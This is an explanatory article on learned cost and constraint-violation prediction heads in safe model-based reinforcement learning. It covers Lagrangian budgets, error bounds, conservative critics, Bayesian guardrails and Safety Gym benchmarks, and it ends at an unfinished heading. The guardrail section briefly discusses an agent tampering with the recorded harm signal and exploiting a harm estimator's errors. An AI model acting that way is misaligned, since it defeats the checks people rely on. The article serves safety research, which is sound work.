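# Learned Cost and Constraint-Violation Prediction Heads in Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

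## What a cost head is and where the idea came from

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) to collect more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, so it can estimate the results of an action before taking it. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain outcomes, such as collisions, spills or an overheated machine, while it pursues the reward.

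A cost head is a network that takes the learned model's internal state as input and estimates the cost signal for one step, a number that is usually 1 if something unsafe happens at that step and 0 if not. Agents with a cost head normally have a reward head too. The two networks look much alike, but the agent uses their outputs differently. It tries to get as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit.

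### The world model underneath

The learned model is usually called a world model. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes it with two functions. An encoder compresses everything the agent has observed and done so far into a vector, the latent state. A predictive distribution then gives the next latent state, reward and safety cost for any action the agent might take. The encoder needs the history because a single observation rarely contains enough information. For example, when a robot turns and a pillar leaves its front camera's view, the latent state has to retain information about the pillar.

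*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains the world model and its reward and cost heads together on recorded sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs. The loss adds up the errors in predicting the next latent state, reconstructing the image, and predicting the recorded reward and cost. The cost head's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the cost that occurred. If the robot hit something and the head had given a cost of 1 a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 0.1, compared with 4.6 if it had given 1%.

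After training, the model can run without camera images. From a latent state and an action, it predicts the next latent state, then repeats the process with a new action. This produces an imagined rollout, 15 steps long in SafeDreamer, and the cost head can score every state in it. A head that predicts cost for one step can therefore warn of a collision ten steps ahead, but only if the predicted states still represent the pillar. A mismatch in the head's inputs also strongly affects its reliability. During training it mostly gets latent states computed from real images, while in a rollout it gets states the model has predicted from its own earlier predictions.

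### A budget for harm

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost signal c and a cost budget d, and asks for the policy π that solves

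maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where E is the average over many episodes run with π. With several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost signal and its own budget.

The budget limits an average over episodes, so individual episodes can exceed it. As and colleagues tested their agent, LAMBDA, in simulated navigation tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. A policy meets that budget if it spends 25 steps of every episode in contact with obstacles, or if it has nine episodes with no unsafe steps and 250 in the tenth.

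To turn the constrained problem into one that ordinary training can handle, most methods use a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. This is an adjustable weight on cost, and the agent maximises reward minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. While cost is over budget, λ goes up. When cost is under budget, λ comes down, but never below zero. The update in LAMBDA is

new λ = max(0, λ + μ × (expected cost − d))

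with μ a step size. Take λ = 0.50, μ = 0.01, a budget of 25 and an expected cost of 40. The new λ is 0.50 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.65. Now suppose a shortcut would bring 10 extra reward and 20 extra cost. At λ = 0.50 the agent is indifferent to it. At 0.65 the shortcut loses 3 points, and training pushes the policy away from it.

The source of the "expected cost" matters a lot. LAMBDA estimates it from learned cost predictions in imagined rollouts. If those predictions miss half of the violations, a true cost of 40 comes out as 20. The same update then lowers λ to 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and the shortcut becomes worth taking. The predictor's error has loosened the constraint when it should have tightened. One SafeDreamer variant avoids this failure by updating λ from the cost recorded in real episodes.

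### Five predictors and one robot

Researchers attach several different predictors of harm to agents, and the names vary between papers. An example shows how they differ. A robot drives straight at a pillar at 1 metre per second and chooses an action every 0.4 seconds. It cannot swerve, but it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. Under its current policy, it drives on, hits the pillar, pushes against it for three steps and then backs off. The table shows what a perfect predictor of each kind would output at three points along the way.

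| Predictor | 2 m from the pillar | 0.4 m from the pillar | At contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost head | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost critic | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety critic, for "drive forward" | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Failure classifier | positive (not failed) | positive (not failed) | negative (failed) |
| Safety value | +1.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The cost head predicts the cost of the current step only. At 0.4 metres, the crash is one step away and no braking can prevent it, but the correct output is still 0 because the crash has not happened yet. The agent has to use the imagined rollout to anticipate future costs.

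A cost critic predicts the total future cost from a latent state under a given policy. In this example the total is 3, for the three steps of contact. Under a policy that brakes in time, it would be 0 from the same position. Designers train the critic so that its output for one state matches the cost of that step plus its output for the next state, usually slightly discounted. The step costs in an imagined rollout come from the cost head, so the head's errors carry over to the critic.

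A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation for a given state and action. If a collision is certain in five steps and the discount is 0.9 per step, the output is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, even though the chance of a crash is 100%. If the action is "brake" and the policy keeps braking afterwards, the output would be 0. The output cannot exceed 1, so it does not distinguish a light tap from a long scrape. As and colleagues, however, use "safety critics" to mean cost critics in the sense above.

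A failure classifier is closely related to a cost head. It labels a latent state as failed or not failed, usually by the sign of its output, which gives a boundary between two regions of latent space. A cost head instead outputs a quantity that the designer can add up over time and compare with a budget.

The safety value builds on such a boundary. It is the smallest safety margin, here the distance left to the pillar, on the robot's future path if the robot takes the best avoiding actions available. From 2 metres away, the robot can stop with 1.5 metres to spare, so the value is 1.5. From 0.4 metres away, it needs 0.1 metres more than it has, so the value is −0.1, and a negative value means that failure is already unavoidable. Among the five, only the safety value depends on what the robot could still do. The two critics depend on what the current policy will do, and the cost head and the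 classifier depend on neither.

### Three precursors, 2016 to 2018

The idea of training a separate network to predict harm came before the agents that attach one to a latent world model. Three papers describe most of the components.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, addressed a forgetting problem. As an agent gets better at avoiding disasters, they disappear from its recent training data, the network forgets that they are bad, and the agent goes back to them. The paper used a "fear model", a classifier that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, and subtracted its output from the learning target. In a toy game about climbing a hill without falling off the edge, agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while the standard agent kept dying periodically.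 In a pole-balancing task, some runs went badly because the model signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used the forecast in a planner. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of controls and outputs the probability of a collision during that sequence. They trained several copies on resampled data, raised the estimate wherever the copies disagreed, and multiplied it by the square of the vehicle's speed, so the robot slows down in unfamiliar places. The planner scored a fixed set of sequences (190 for a small quadrotor, 49 for a model car) and carried out the first action of the lowest-cost one. The car had 13% fewer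 crashes above 0.6 metres per second than a version that ignored uncertainty, though this result is based on two runs of each. The quadrotor also crashed less but took longer to reach its target speed.

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted to enforce a limit at every step, whereas a budget only limits an average. Their network predicts how the next action will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature, assuming the change is proportional to the action. A "safety layer" then makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the prediction within the limit. Say the temperature is 70, the limit is 72, and each unit of action adds 4 degrees. If the policy proposes an action of 1, the predicted temperature is 74, so the layer cuts the action to 0.5. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the correction takes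 about three lines of code.

Dalal and colleagues counted no violations with this layer across four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. This is a strong result, but the tasks were fairly easy. A ball or a spaceship had to stay away from walls, the limits included some slack, and the effects of an action showed up within a few steps. The count also excludes the 1,000 random-action episodes per task used for training data, which ended whenever the object crossed a boundary.

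### Where the labels come from, and why there are so few

All of these predictors learn from examples labeled as unsafe, either by a person or automatically. A simulator can provide the labels because it detects when two objects touch. Huang and colleagues used a driving simulator that returns a cost of 1 when the car collides or leaves the road, and a racing game that they modified to return 1 when any wheel skids. On real machines, sensors can do this instead. Dalal and colleagues consider temperatures, pressures and distances, each with a threshold, and Kahn and colleagues fitted impact switches to the front of their car.

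The remaining labels come from people. In the quadrotor trials, a human pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the algorithm recorded each intervention as a collision. This protects the hardware, but the label then reflects the pilot's judgement, and some of those flights might have cleared the obstacle. Automatic labels also depend on human judgement, since Lipton and colleagues had to decide that every lost life in an Atari game would count as a catastrophe.

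Whatever the source, violations are rare, and they get rarer as the agent improves. In a recording of 1,000 steps with 20 violations, a head that always outputs "safe" is 98% accurate but misses every violation. A head that catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 40 safe steps is clearly the better choice for a robot, even though its accuracy is only 95.5%.

Accuracy hides the difference between the two heads because it counts two kinds of error equally, though their consequences are very different. A false-safe is an unsafe outcome predicted to be safe, and a false alarm is a safe outcome predicted to be unsafe. The always-safe head has 20 false-safes out of 20 violations and no false alarms. The other head has 5 false-safes and 40 false alarms. Moving the threshold at which a prediction counts as a warning reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Kahn and colleagues describe both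 extremes for uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too optimistic, the robot may fail catastrophically, and if they are too pessimistic, it ends up "perpetually scared" and performs poorly.

The rarity of unsafe steps makes training harder as well as scoring. A head that predicts a 2% risk at every step, regardless of the latent state, already has a low average loss on this recording, and the 980 safe steps have the most influence on further training. Lipton and colleagues got around this by storing danger states and safe states separately and drawing half of each training batch from each store. Huang and colleagues gave unsafe steps more weight and reported that this may help reduce the cost, though the right weight depends on the environment.

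A head trained on a rebalanced, even mix of safe and unsafe steps overstates the risk when it runs where 2% of steps are unsafe. By Bayes' rule, an output of 0.9 then corresponds to a real probability of about 16%. This is fine if people only use the output to rank actions, but it is a problem if they add the outputs up and compare the sum with a budget.

Even a network with low error on held-out data may not produce a good safety layer. Dalal and colleagues collected training data in two ways, either repeating one random action through each episode or choosing a new random action at every step. Repeating the action made the network's predictions of the safety signal more accurate, but the safety layer built on it worked less well. They concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the prediction error.

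### Shaping the policy, or checking its actions

One way an agent can use a forecast of harm is to shape its policy during training. LAMBDA generates imagined rollouts, estimates reward and cost along them, and updates the policy by following gradients back through the world model. The robot then acts on the policy alone, without checking each action against predicted cost. This is fast at run time and lets the agent make most of its mistakes in imagination. But Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy can keep the biases of the imagined experience even after it stops using the model.

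The other way is to use the forecast at run time to choose or block actions, as Kahn's planner and Dalal's safety layer do. In later designs, a recovery policy takes over when predicted risk gets too high, or a safety filter replaces a proposed action with a safer one. Each action is then chosen or checked using a fresh prediction. This takes computing time, which is why Huang and colleagues built a version of SafeDreamer that trains a policy instead of planning at every step.

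As Wang and colleagues note, optimisation during run-time planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 500 action sequences, 100 of which would end in a collision, and the predictor misses 5% of those, so five dangerous plans pass the check. If cutting close to obstacles is also the quickest way to the goal, those five have the highest predicted reward of the plans that passed, and the planner picks one of them. A predictor that misses 5% of collisions in a random sample of plans can therefore do much worse on the plans the robot carries out.

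### Why a separate forecast appeals to alignment researchers

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and one of its standard problems is that an agent can cause harm while pursuing a legitimate goal. Subtracting a penalty from the reward is the obvious fix, but it worked poorly when Dalal and colleagues tried it. They penalized the agent for coming within a set distance of a wall and tested six distances. At every distance, a significant share of episodes still ended in violations, and the best distance varied between tasks with no pattern. A penalty also leaves little to inspect, because the agent learns a single number that combines progress and danger.

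A cost head keeps the forecast of harm separate from the objective, so people can read and test it without having to understand the policy. They can log its output at every step, compare it with what happened, and count the unsafe outcomes it predicted to be safe. If a robot hits a pillar, they can also work out which part failed. If the imagined rollout had no pillar in it, the dynamics model was wrong. If the pillar was there and the predicted cost was 0, the head was wrong. If the head predicted a collision and the robot drove on anyway, the planner or the weight on cost was at fault. Wang and colleagues organise their survey around this kind of tracing, and separate prediction from evaluation to tell incorrect predictions from unsafe choices.

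A cost head's forecast is easy to read, but the latent state behind it is much harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues warn that a latent state may compress information about hazards or make it hard to audit, and that two histories can look equivalent for predicting reward while differing in something the agent needs to know to act safely. The head cannot recover information that the encoder discarded. It also covers only the harms that somebody labelled, so a head trained on collision flags will output 0 while the robot spills a tray of acid.

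## Formal analysis of an imperfect harm predictor

Even if the labels cover every harm that matters, the cost head and the world model make small errors at each step, and the agent adds up its predictions over many steps. The simulation lemma bounds how far that total can be from the true value. Kearns and Singh first proved it in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

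### How errors per step add up

Suppose each step's cost lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives a cost t steps ahead the weight γ^t. The total discounted cost therefore cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

The head error e_c is the largest gap between the predicted and true cost of any step. The transition error e_p is the largest total-variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With e_p = 0.001, the model might predict a 2.9% chance of ending up next to a pillar when the true chance is 3.0%.

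For a fixed policy, let D be the largest error in the predicted total cost from any state. Three things contribute to it:

- The head misjudges the cost of the current step by at most e_c.
- The model gets the next state wrong. The totals that follow from two different states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so this adds at most γ·e_p/(1−γ).
- Even from the correct next state, the predicted total is off by up to D, which discounting reduces to γ·D.

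So D ≤ e_c + γ·e_p/(1−γ) + γ·D, and solving for D gives

D ≤ e_c/(1−γ) + γ·e_p/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99, e_c = 0.01 and e_p = 0.001, the head contributes 1 to the error bound and the transition model contributes 9.9, so the predicted total cost could be off by up to 10.9. The model contributes almost ten times as much as the head, even though its error per step is ten times smaller, because a wrong cost affects only one step, while a wrong transition can put the rollout in a state where every later cost is wrong too. Halving the head error would lower the bound to 10.4, and halving the transition error would lower it to 5.95.

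This imbalance depends on the horizon. In a 15-step rollout without discounting, the same error rates mean the head contributes at most 0.15 to the error and the model at most 0.105, so the two matter about equally. But agents usually add a cost critic's estimate of the costs after the rollout ends, which makes the horizon long again.

The lemma also gives a worst-case bound, which is uninformative once e_p passes about 0.01, because for γ = 0.99 it then exceeds 100, the largest total possible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute this to how the standard proof treats compounding probability errors. The proof in effect bounds the chance that the imagined and real paths have separated by step t at t × e_p, which eventually passes 100%. The chance is at most 1 − (1−e_p)^t, and summing that quantity instead reduces the model contribution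 from 9.9 to 9.0 in the example, and from 198 to 66 at e_p = 0.02.

It matters a lot which states the errors come from. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the error in the total as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the paths the policy takes in the real environment. Developers, however, measure errors on recorded data, usually collected by an earlier policy. A second version of the lemma in the 2022 survey accounts for this mismatch by adding a term for how far the new policy departs from the old one. Training changes the policy, so this term tends to grow as the agent improves.

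The always-safe head misses every violation in data where 2% of steps are unsafe, yet its average error is only 0.02. The bound then allows an error of 2 in the discounted total, and the actual error is about that large, because the head predicts 0 and the true total is about 2. The bound holds, but an agent with a budget of 1 would exceed its budget without warning.

### Why a planner picks the favourable errors

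The simulation lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance, so it does not cover a planner's preference for plans with optimistic errors. The earlier example of missed collisions showed this effect with yes-or-no predictions, but it also occurs with predicted total costs. Suppose a planner has 500 candidate plans, each with a true total cost of 1.0, and the predictor's error on each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The lowest of 500 draws is typically about 3 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen plan has a predicted cost of about 0.09, even though its true cost is 1.0 and the predictions are right on average. The chosen plan's predicted cost would be about 0.54 with 10 candidates and 0.25 with 100, so searching more candidates makes the prediction more misleading.

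The independence assumption makes this example harsher than most real cases. Similar plans pass through similar latent states and the same head, so they share errors. If all 500 plans shared three quarters of the error variance, the chosen plan's predicted cost would be 0.54. If they shared all of it, selection would add no bias, though the shared error could still be dangerous. The example also assumes equal true costs. If true costs varied as much as the errors, half of the apparent reduction in cost would be real.

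One defence is to raise the predictions on average, so that the selected plan's predicted risk is close to its actual risk. Another is to prove a bound that holds for every action at once, and therefore for whichever action the planner selects. Such a bound is stronger, but it requires assumptions about untried actions.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) pushes predictions upwards. Its agent has no world model, but it has a safety critic. The environment gives a label of 1 when the agent fails, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of an episode is therefore the probability of failing in it, and the constraint is that this probability must not exceed a threshold χ.

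The critic's training loss includes an extra term that raises the critic's output for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data. This makes unfamiliar actions look riskier but leaves the predicted risk of familiar ones roughly unchanged.

The agent also uses the critic to check actions before it takes them. It samples an action from its policy and accepts it if the critic's output is at most (1−γ) × (χ − recent failure rate). With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.0002, which is a very fine distinction for a neural network to make. If the recent failure rate exceeds χ, the limit is negative and no valid probability can meet it. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not it passes.

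The main theorem bounds the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability,

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. δ limits how much the policy can change in one update, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are). ε_C is the largest change in failure risk that the new policy causes in any state.

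The guarantee holds only if the critic's overestimate, Δ, outweighs the risk from changing the policy. At the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 × ε_C. Nobody can compute ε_C before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its worst case, 2, which requires Δ to be greater than 28. That is impossible because the critic's output cannot exceed 1. For the worst-case guarantee to apply, δ would have to be hundreds of times smaller. The real ε_C is probably far below 2, but confirming this would require knowing a maximum over all states.

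Developers can partly check Δ by comparing predicted risk with how often the agent fails, though at failure rates near 3% this takes many episodes. They cannot check the theory's condition on the weight of the extra loss term, because the condition includes a constant that depends on the unknown environment. Bharadhwaj and colleagues got nearly the same performance with weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so that condition probably does not explain the results.

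Selection also affects this method, because Δ averages over the actions the policy would choose, but the agent takes the lowest-scoring of up to 100. Suppose the critic overestimates risk by 0.10 on average, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.05. If all 100 actions are equally risky, the critic underestimates the chosen action's risk by about 0.025.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues report failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier methods on simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking tasks. But they report "quite a few failures" with χ set to 0. They attribute these mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which the theorem does not model, and state in an appendix that the guarantee does not hold in that period. Average failures fell below the threshold after about 500 episodes.

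### How large a penalty has to be

Dalal and colleagues found no penalty that reliably kept an agent away from walls. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large a penalty needs to be under certain conditions. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that an engineer can specify which states are unsafe. Some other states are "irrecoverable", meaning that every sequence of actions from them leads to an unsafe state, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. The key assumption is that the agent always reaches an unsafe state within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable one.

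The method treats an unsafe state as permanent. Once there, the agent receives −C at every step forever. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the best policy always avoids unsafe and irrecoverable states when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

This follows from comparing the best case for a fatal action with the worst case for a safe one. The fatal action can earn r_max for at most H* steps and then −C forever. The safe action earns at least r_min forever. The condition on C makes the safe action's total larger.

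With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if failure comes within 10 steps, 1.7 if it comes within 100, and 151 if it comes within 500. The threshold rises because discounting reduces the weight of a distant failure. A penalty large enough for a car about to crash can therefore be far too small for a machine that slowly overheats.

This calculation requires the true dynamics. Thomas and colleagues extend it to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent evaluates each action by the worst state in its set. If some action has a value of at least r_min/(1−γ), the action with the highest value is safe. Far from the training data, the sets become large and there may be no such action, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

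This guarantee depends on calibration, which tests can disprove but not prove. A million correct predictions do not show that the predicted set will contain the next state when the agent takes an action it has never tried. The limit H* is easier to check in some systems. For example, an engineer can calculate a car's braking time. The guarantee has a further gap for an agent with a cost head, because the head has to learn which states are unsafe, while Thomas and colleagues assume a function that correctly identifies them.

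The algorithm used in the experiments also differs from the one analysed. It averages the predictions of an ensemble, which is a set of neural networks trained from different random starting points. Using the worst prediction instead was too conservative and harmed exploration. On four simulated robots, the algorithm committed a fraction of the violations that model-free methods did, with similar or better reward. These results are evidence for combining short-horizon prediction with a large penalty, but the theorem does not cover this algorithm.

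Their appendix outlines an extension to random environments, but it does not work as written. They call an action irrecoverable if its chance of eventual failure is at least p whatever the agent does next, and they assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. With non-negative rewards, a suitable penalty exists only if q·γ^H is greater than p, but q cannot exceed p, as they note. An allowed action might fail immediately with probability just under p, and a penalty would then lower its value at least as much as that of a forbidden action that fails later.

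In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent instead estimates the size of the penalty during training from the lowest and highest rewards and values it has seen so far.

### Adding a charge for uncertainty

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a cautious backup policy, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data. It learns a world model that outputs a predicted next state and an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. To evaluate an action, the method estimates the total cost of taking it and then following the backup policy. At each step it uses

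inflated cost = predicted cost + λ × model uncertainty

The agent takes the new policy's action only if the cost so far plus the discounted inflated estimate stays below the budget. Otherwise the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has accumulated a cost of 18 after 50 steps, and γ = 0.99, so future costs have a weight of 0.99^50 ≈ 0.6. With an inflated estimate of 10, the total is 18 + 6 = 24, and the agent continues. With an estimate of 13, the total is 25.8, and the backup policy takes over.

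Adding λ times the model's uncertainty to each step's cost replaces a search through all plausible models for the one with the highest cost. In the theory, λ contains the factor γ/(1−γ), which also amplifies transition errors in the simulation lemma. λ also grows with the number of state dimensions and shrinks as the environment gets noisier. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1, four state dimensions, noise of 0.1 and a confidence factor of 2, λ is about 5,900. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds about 6 to a step whose real cost cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is very cautious until the model is very accurate. LAMBDA is pessimistic in a related way, using the highest-cost model among several plausible ones.

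If the assumptions hold, then with high probability the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The two most important assumptions are that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty for every state and action, and that the backup policy meets the budget in every model that was plausible at the start. Developers can test the backup policy by running it, at least in the conditions they expect. They can test the uncertainty estimates on held-out data and correct them, but only where they have data. The proof also assumes known limits on how complex and how abrupt the dynamics are, which nobody can measure directly on a real robot.

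In practice, Wendl and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks, and they learn the cost function too. Their agent stayed within budget in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the backup policy had trained on. It also stayed within budget on a remote-controlled race car driving around three tyres, where it earned about twice the backup policy's reward over five random seeds. These results suggest that ensemble disagreement was good enough in those settings. It could still fail if all the networks made the same mistake, because they would then agree and the penalty for uncertainty would be small.

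### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of theories about the world, each of which assigns a probability of harm to an action. Each theory has a prior weight, which is updated on the data to give a posterior weight that measures how plausible the theory is. Averaging over the theories can give a wrong estimate if the true one is in the minority, so the proposed guardrail uses the highest harm probability among the theories that are still plausible.

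To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an example with four theories and α = 0.05:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted probability of harm | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.40 | yes |
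| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | no |

The weighted average is 6.2%, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 10% would allow this one if it used the average. It blocks the action because it uses the cautious estimate, which is 40%.

α must be below 0.05 times the prior weight of the true theory for the estimate to be an upper bound on the true risk with 95% confidence. The bound then holds at all times and for all actions at once, so a planner cannot invalidate it by searching for actions whose risk is underestimated. The data points also need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

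The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. The paper's experiment meets this condition by construction. In it, an agent chooses among ten actions and "explodes" if its reward passes a threshold. There are 1,024 possible theories with equal prior weights, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging.

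There is no way to check that the set of theories used by a learned world model contains the true one. An ensemble of a few networks almost certainly does not contain an exact description of a road or a kitchen. When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth overall, which can still be wrong about rare harms.

The harm label causes another problem, because one theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the system records harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, and after that the data favour the theory about the record. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories while the recording still works. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A single cost head lacks this protection because it learns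 only from the recorded signal.

The bound also assumes exact posterior weights, which take far too much computation to obtain for a large model. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but the estimates would have errors, and a planner could again select for those errors. They list this as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit the estimator's errors.

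## Benchmark tests of policies trained under a predicted cost budget

Developers cannot check most of the assumptions behind these guarantees, so they mostly judge an agent by experiment. They train a policy in a simulator, run it for several episodes and count the unsafe steps.

### Safety Gym and its three measures

LAMBDA's tests come from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. The release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

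*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presents a suite with three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and must first learn to walk. Each robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. It should avoid hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and gremlins (moving objects). The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

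The cost signal is the same for every kind of danger, and the designer decides which events produce a cost. The easier goal task has one vase, but hitting it adds no cost, so a correct cost head for that task outputs 0 when the robot knocks the vase over.

LAMBDA's budget of 25 per episode comes from Ray and colleagues, who also recommend three measures:

- The reward return is the total reward in an episode, averaged over several episodes.
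- The cost return is the total cost in an episode, averaged in the same way. It should stay within the budget.
- The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of training steps. A run that averages exactly 25 per episode has a cost rate of 0.025.

The cost rate matters because every unsafe step during training would be an accident on a real machine. Many comparisons still report only the return and cost of the final policy, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate has weaknesses. Averaging over a long run can hide a bad start, and a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

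In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after the software connecting it to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. They added a racing car, an ant-like robot, tasks with speed limits, and more realistic camera views. They kept the budget of 25 when comparing safe learning algorithms.

### How LAMBDA trains under predicted costs

Ray and colleagues point out that agents without stored experience or a model must keep having accidents to learn about them. LAMBDA has both, and it alternates between running an episode in the simulator and taking 100 training steps on stored data.

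LAMBDA starts each training step by updating a recurrent world model on 32 stored sequences of 50 time steps. The model computes each latent state from the previous one, the last action and the new camera image. As and colleagues made the cost head a classifier because the cost in these tasks is always 0 or 1, and they gave unsafe time steps more weight in its loss.

LAMBDA uses stochastic weight averaging to produce the several plausible world models its agent needs. It records the network's weights every 200 training steps and keeps a running estimate of their average and spread. It then draws new sets of weights from a normal distribution with that average and spread, and each set defines a slightly different world model. This takes less memory and computation than training an ensemble, but the models may share the same errors because they all come from one training run.

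LAMBDA samples five models and uses each one to simulate 15 steps under the current policy from each of the 1,600 stored states. Over 100 training steps, this adds up to 12 million simulated steps for every real episode. Each model's reward and cost estimates also include the two critics' predictions for the time after those 15 steps.

LAMBDA takes the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate from the five results, and the two can come from different models. The optimistic reward estimate encourages the agent to try behaviour that might work well, while the pessimistic cost estimate keeps it away from behaviour that any of the five models predicts to be costly.

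Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Sampled model | Predicted reward | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 13 | 19 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 |
| 4 | 12 | 31 |
| 5 | 11 | 24 |

The average cost is 22, within the budget of 25. LAMBDA uses the cost of 31 from model 4, so it treats the policy as 6 over budget, and it pairs that cost with the reward of 13 from model 2.

This protection is incomplete even if the models have no errors in common. If the real environment's cost were a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five estimates, it would exceed all of them one time in six.

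### The augmented Lagrangian

LAMBDA maximises predicted reward minus a penalty Ψ, which depends on the predicted cost C, the budget d, the Lagrange multiplier λ and the step size μ:

Ψ = λ(C − d) + (μ/2)(C − d)² if λ + μ(C − d) ≥ 0

Ψ = −λ²/(2μ) otherwise

An ordinary Lagrangian has only the λ(C − d) term. Adding the squared term makes the penalty respond to an overrun immediately, because one extra unit of cost then lowers the objective by about λ + μ(C − d), the value λ will have after its next update. The second line applies when the policy is so far under budget that λ would fall below zero. Ψ is then constant, so cost does not influence the policy.

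With λ = 0.50 and μ = 0.01 as before, and C = 31, the penalty is 0.50 × 6 + 0.005 × 36 = 3.18. A shortcut that adds 1 to the reward and 2 to the cost would raise the penalty to 4.32. This would lower the objective by 0.14, so training pushes the policy away from the shortcut. If LAMBDA had used the average cost of 22, the same shortcut would have raised the objective by 0.04.

LAMBDA can follow gradients back through the world model because its policy outputs a mean and a spread, and each action is the mean plus the spread times random noise. The imagined future is therefore a smooth function of the policy's output, so the training software can calculate how turning slightly further left at one imagined step would change the predicted cost of the following steps. In this calculation, As and colleagues leave out how a different action now also changes what the policy sees and does later.

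The slope of the predicted cost therefore matters as well as its level. A head that predicts the same risk for every latent state has zero slope everywhere, so the policy can't use it to steer toward lower risk.

### LAMBDA's results on six tasks

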